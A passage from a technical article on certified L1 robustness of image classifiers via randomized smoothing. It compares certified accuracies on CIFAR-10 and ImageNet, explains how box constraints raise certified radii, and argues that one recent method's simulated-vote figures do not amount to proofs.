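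Smoothing therefore reduces clean accuracy much more than L1 adversarial training, after which Croce and Hein's network still had a clean accuracy of 87.1%. The obvious cause is the strong noise. At λ ≈ 6.1, only about 250 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image carry any information in each noisy copy.

On ImageNet, certified accuracy falls more slowly as the radius grows.

| L1 radius | Laplace, Lecuyer | Laplace, Teng | Uniform | Uniform with stability training |
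|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42.8 | 48 | 55 | 60 |
| 1 | 39.5 | 40 | 49 | 55 |
| 2 | 22.8 | 26 | 42 | 48 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 19 | 33 | 43 |
| 4 | – | 14 | 25 | 39 |

Levine and Feizi's deterministic method did better than uniform noise at all three noise levels they tried on ImageNet. With uniform noise and stability training, certified accuracy at radius 4 is 39% on ImageNet, compared with about 28% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has 1,000 classes instead of ten. This fits the theory, because the same noise gives the same L1 radius for the same vote whatever the image size, and a larger image has more values left from which to recognise the object.

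### How far is this from radius 12?

None of these networks could be certified at radius 12, because the strongest noise had λ ≈ 6.1 and the radius cannot exceed λ. With uniform noise and a 90% vote, radius 12 would require λ = 15. At that noise level, only about 100 values in each CIFAR-10 image would carry information.

The gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy is large even at radius 4. Interpolating between the scores of Croce and Hein's L1-trained network at radii 0 and 8 gives an estimated robust accuracy of roughly 79% under attack, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% for the smoothed network. About 24 points of the difference come from the smoothed network's lower clean accuracy. The other 18 or so come from images that it classifies correctly but cannot certify, some of which are probably robust at this radius.

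The highest certified figure at a larger radius is the 45.66% at radius 5.54 mentioned earlier, which comes from a method that doesn't use smoothing.

Smoothing gets closer to the usual test radius for L2 than for L1. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary Gaussian smoothing certified 41.4% of CIFAR-10 images at the usual L2 radius of 0.5 and 21.8% at an L2 radius of 1.0. The larger radius covers L-infinity attacks only up to about 4.6/255, not the usual 8/255. With smoothing, L1 robustness is therefore harder to guarantee than L2 robustness at the usual radii, because of the size of the L1 radius and not a dimension limit.

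The mismatch is even greater on ImageNet, where Croce and Hein tested L1 attacks at radii of 60 and 255, while the certificates in the table go no higher than 4. Attack tests use larger radii for larger images, but the provable radius does not grow with image size.

### What the box constraint adds

The cube argument allows changes that would take pixel values below 0 or above 1. In *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints*, Voracek and Hein (2023) derived certificates that exclude these changes. They report significant improvements in certified L1 robustness without changing the classifier or the noise.

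Accounting for the limits of the box can increase the certified radius. By the overlap formula, a given L1 budget reduces the cubes' overlap most when the attacker puts the whole change into one value. With λ = 2 and p = 0.9, moving one value by 1.6 would be enough to threaten the majority. But no value can move by more than 1 inside the box, so the attacker has to change a second value too, which reduces the overlap less for the same total change. To threaten the majority, the attacker must move one value by 1 and another by 0.8, which leaves an overlap of ¾ × ⅘, or 60%. The certified radius therefore rises from 1.6 to 1.8.

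At λ ≈ 6.1, the same calculation raises the radius for a 90% vote from 4.8 to 5.9. Even with a unanimous vote, the radius could not exceed 8.4, so the box constraint alone is not enough to reach radius 12 at that noise level. The calculation requires independent noise, so it does not apply to Levine and Feizi's linked split points.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

The geometry of L1 has recently helped with certificates for few-pixel attacks. Many verification programs compute linear bounds on a network's outputs. Such bounds need a convex set of changes, so the programs have to use the convex hull of the few-pixel set. The previous section described that hull for values that can all move equally far. *Tight Robustness Certification through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) shows that when each value has a different amount of room to move, an L1-like shape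 stretched by different amounts in different directions replaces the L1 ball.

For L1 attacks, Lin and colleagues report by far the highest figures. With uniform noise, their method reaches 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3. On ImageNet, it reaches 71.6% and 49.9% at the same radii. Their base classifiers were not trained on noisy images.

However, the method simulates the base classifier's votes on noisy images instead of counting real ones. It uses a linear approximation to predict how noise would affect the network's outputs, fits a probability distribution to the prediction, and draws the votes from that distribution. The confidence bound covers the random error in those draws, but not the error in the approximation. The theory also covers only Gaussian noise and L2, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.

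Their own comparison suggests that the approximation fails badly. At an L2 radius of zero, certified accuracy requires little more than a correct majority vote. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, counting real votes gave 8.4%, while the approximation gave 85.4% at the same noise level. The real votes directly measure how the network behaves under noise, so the 85.4% figure cannot describe the smoothed classifier. It looks more like the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

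Lin and colleagues' L1 figures should therefore not count as proofs. The best L1 certificates based on smoothing still appear to be those of Levine and Feizi (2021) and Voracek and Hein (2023).
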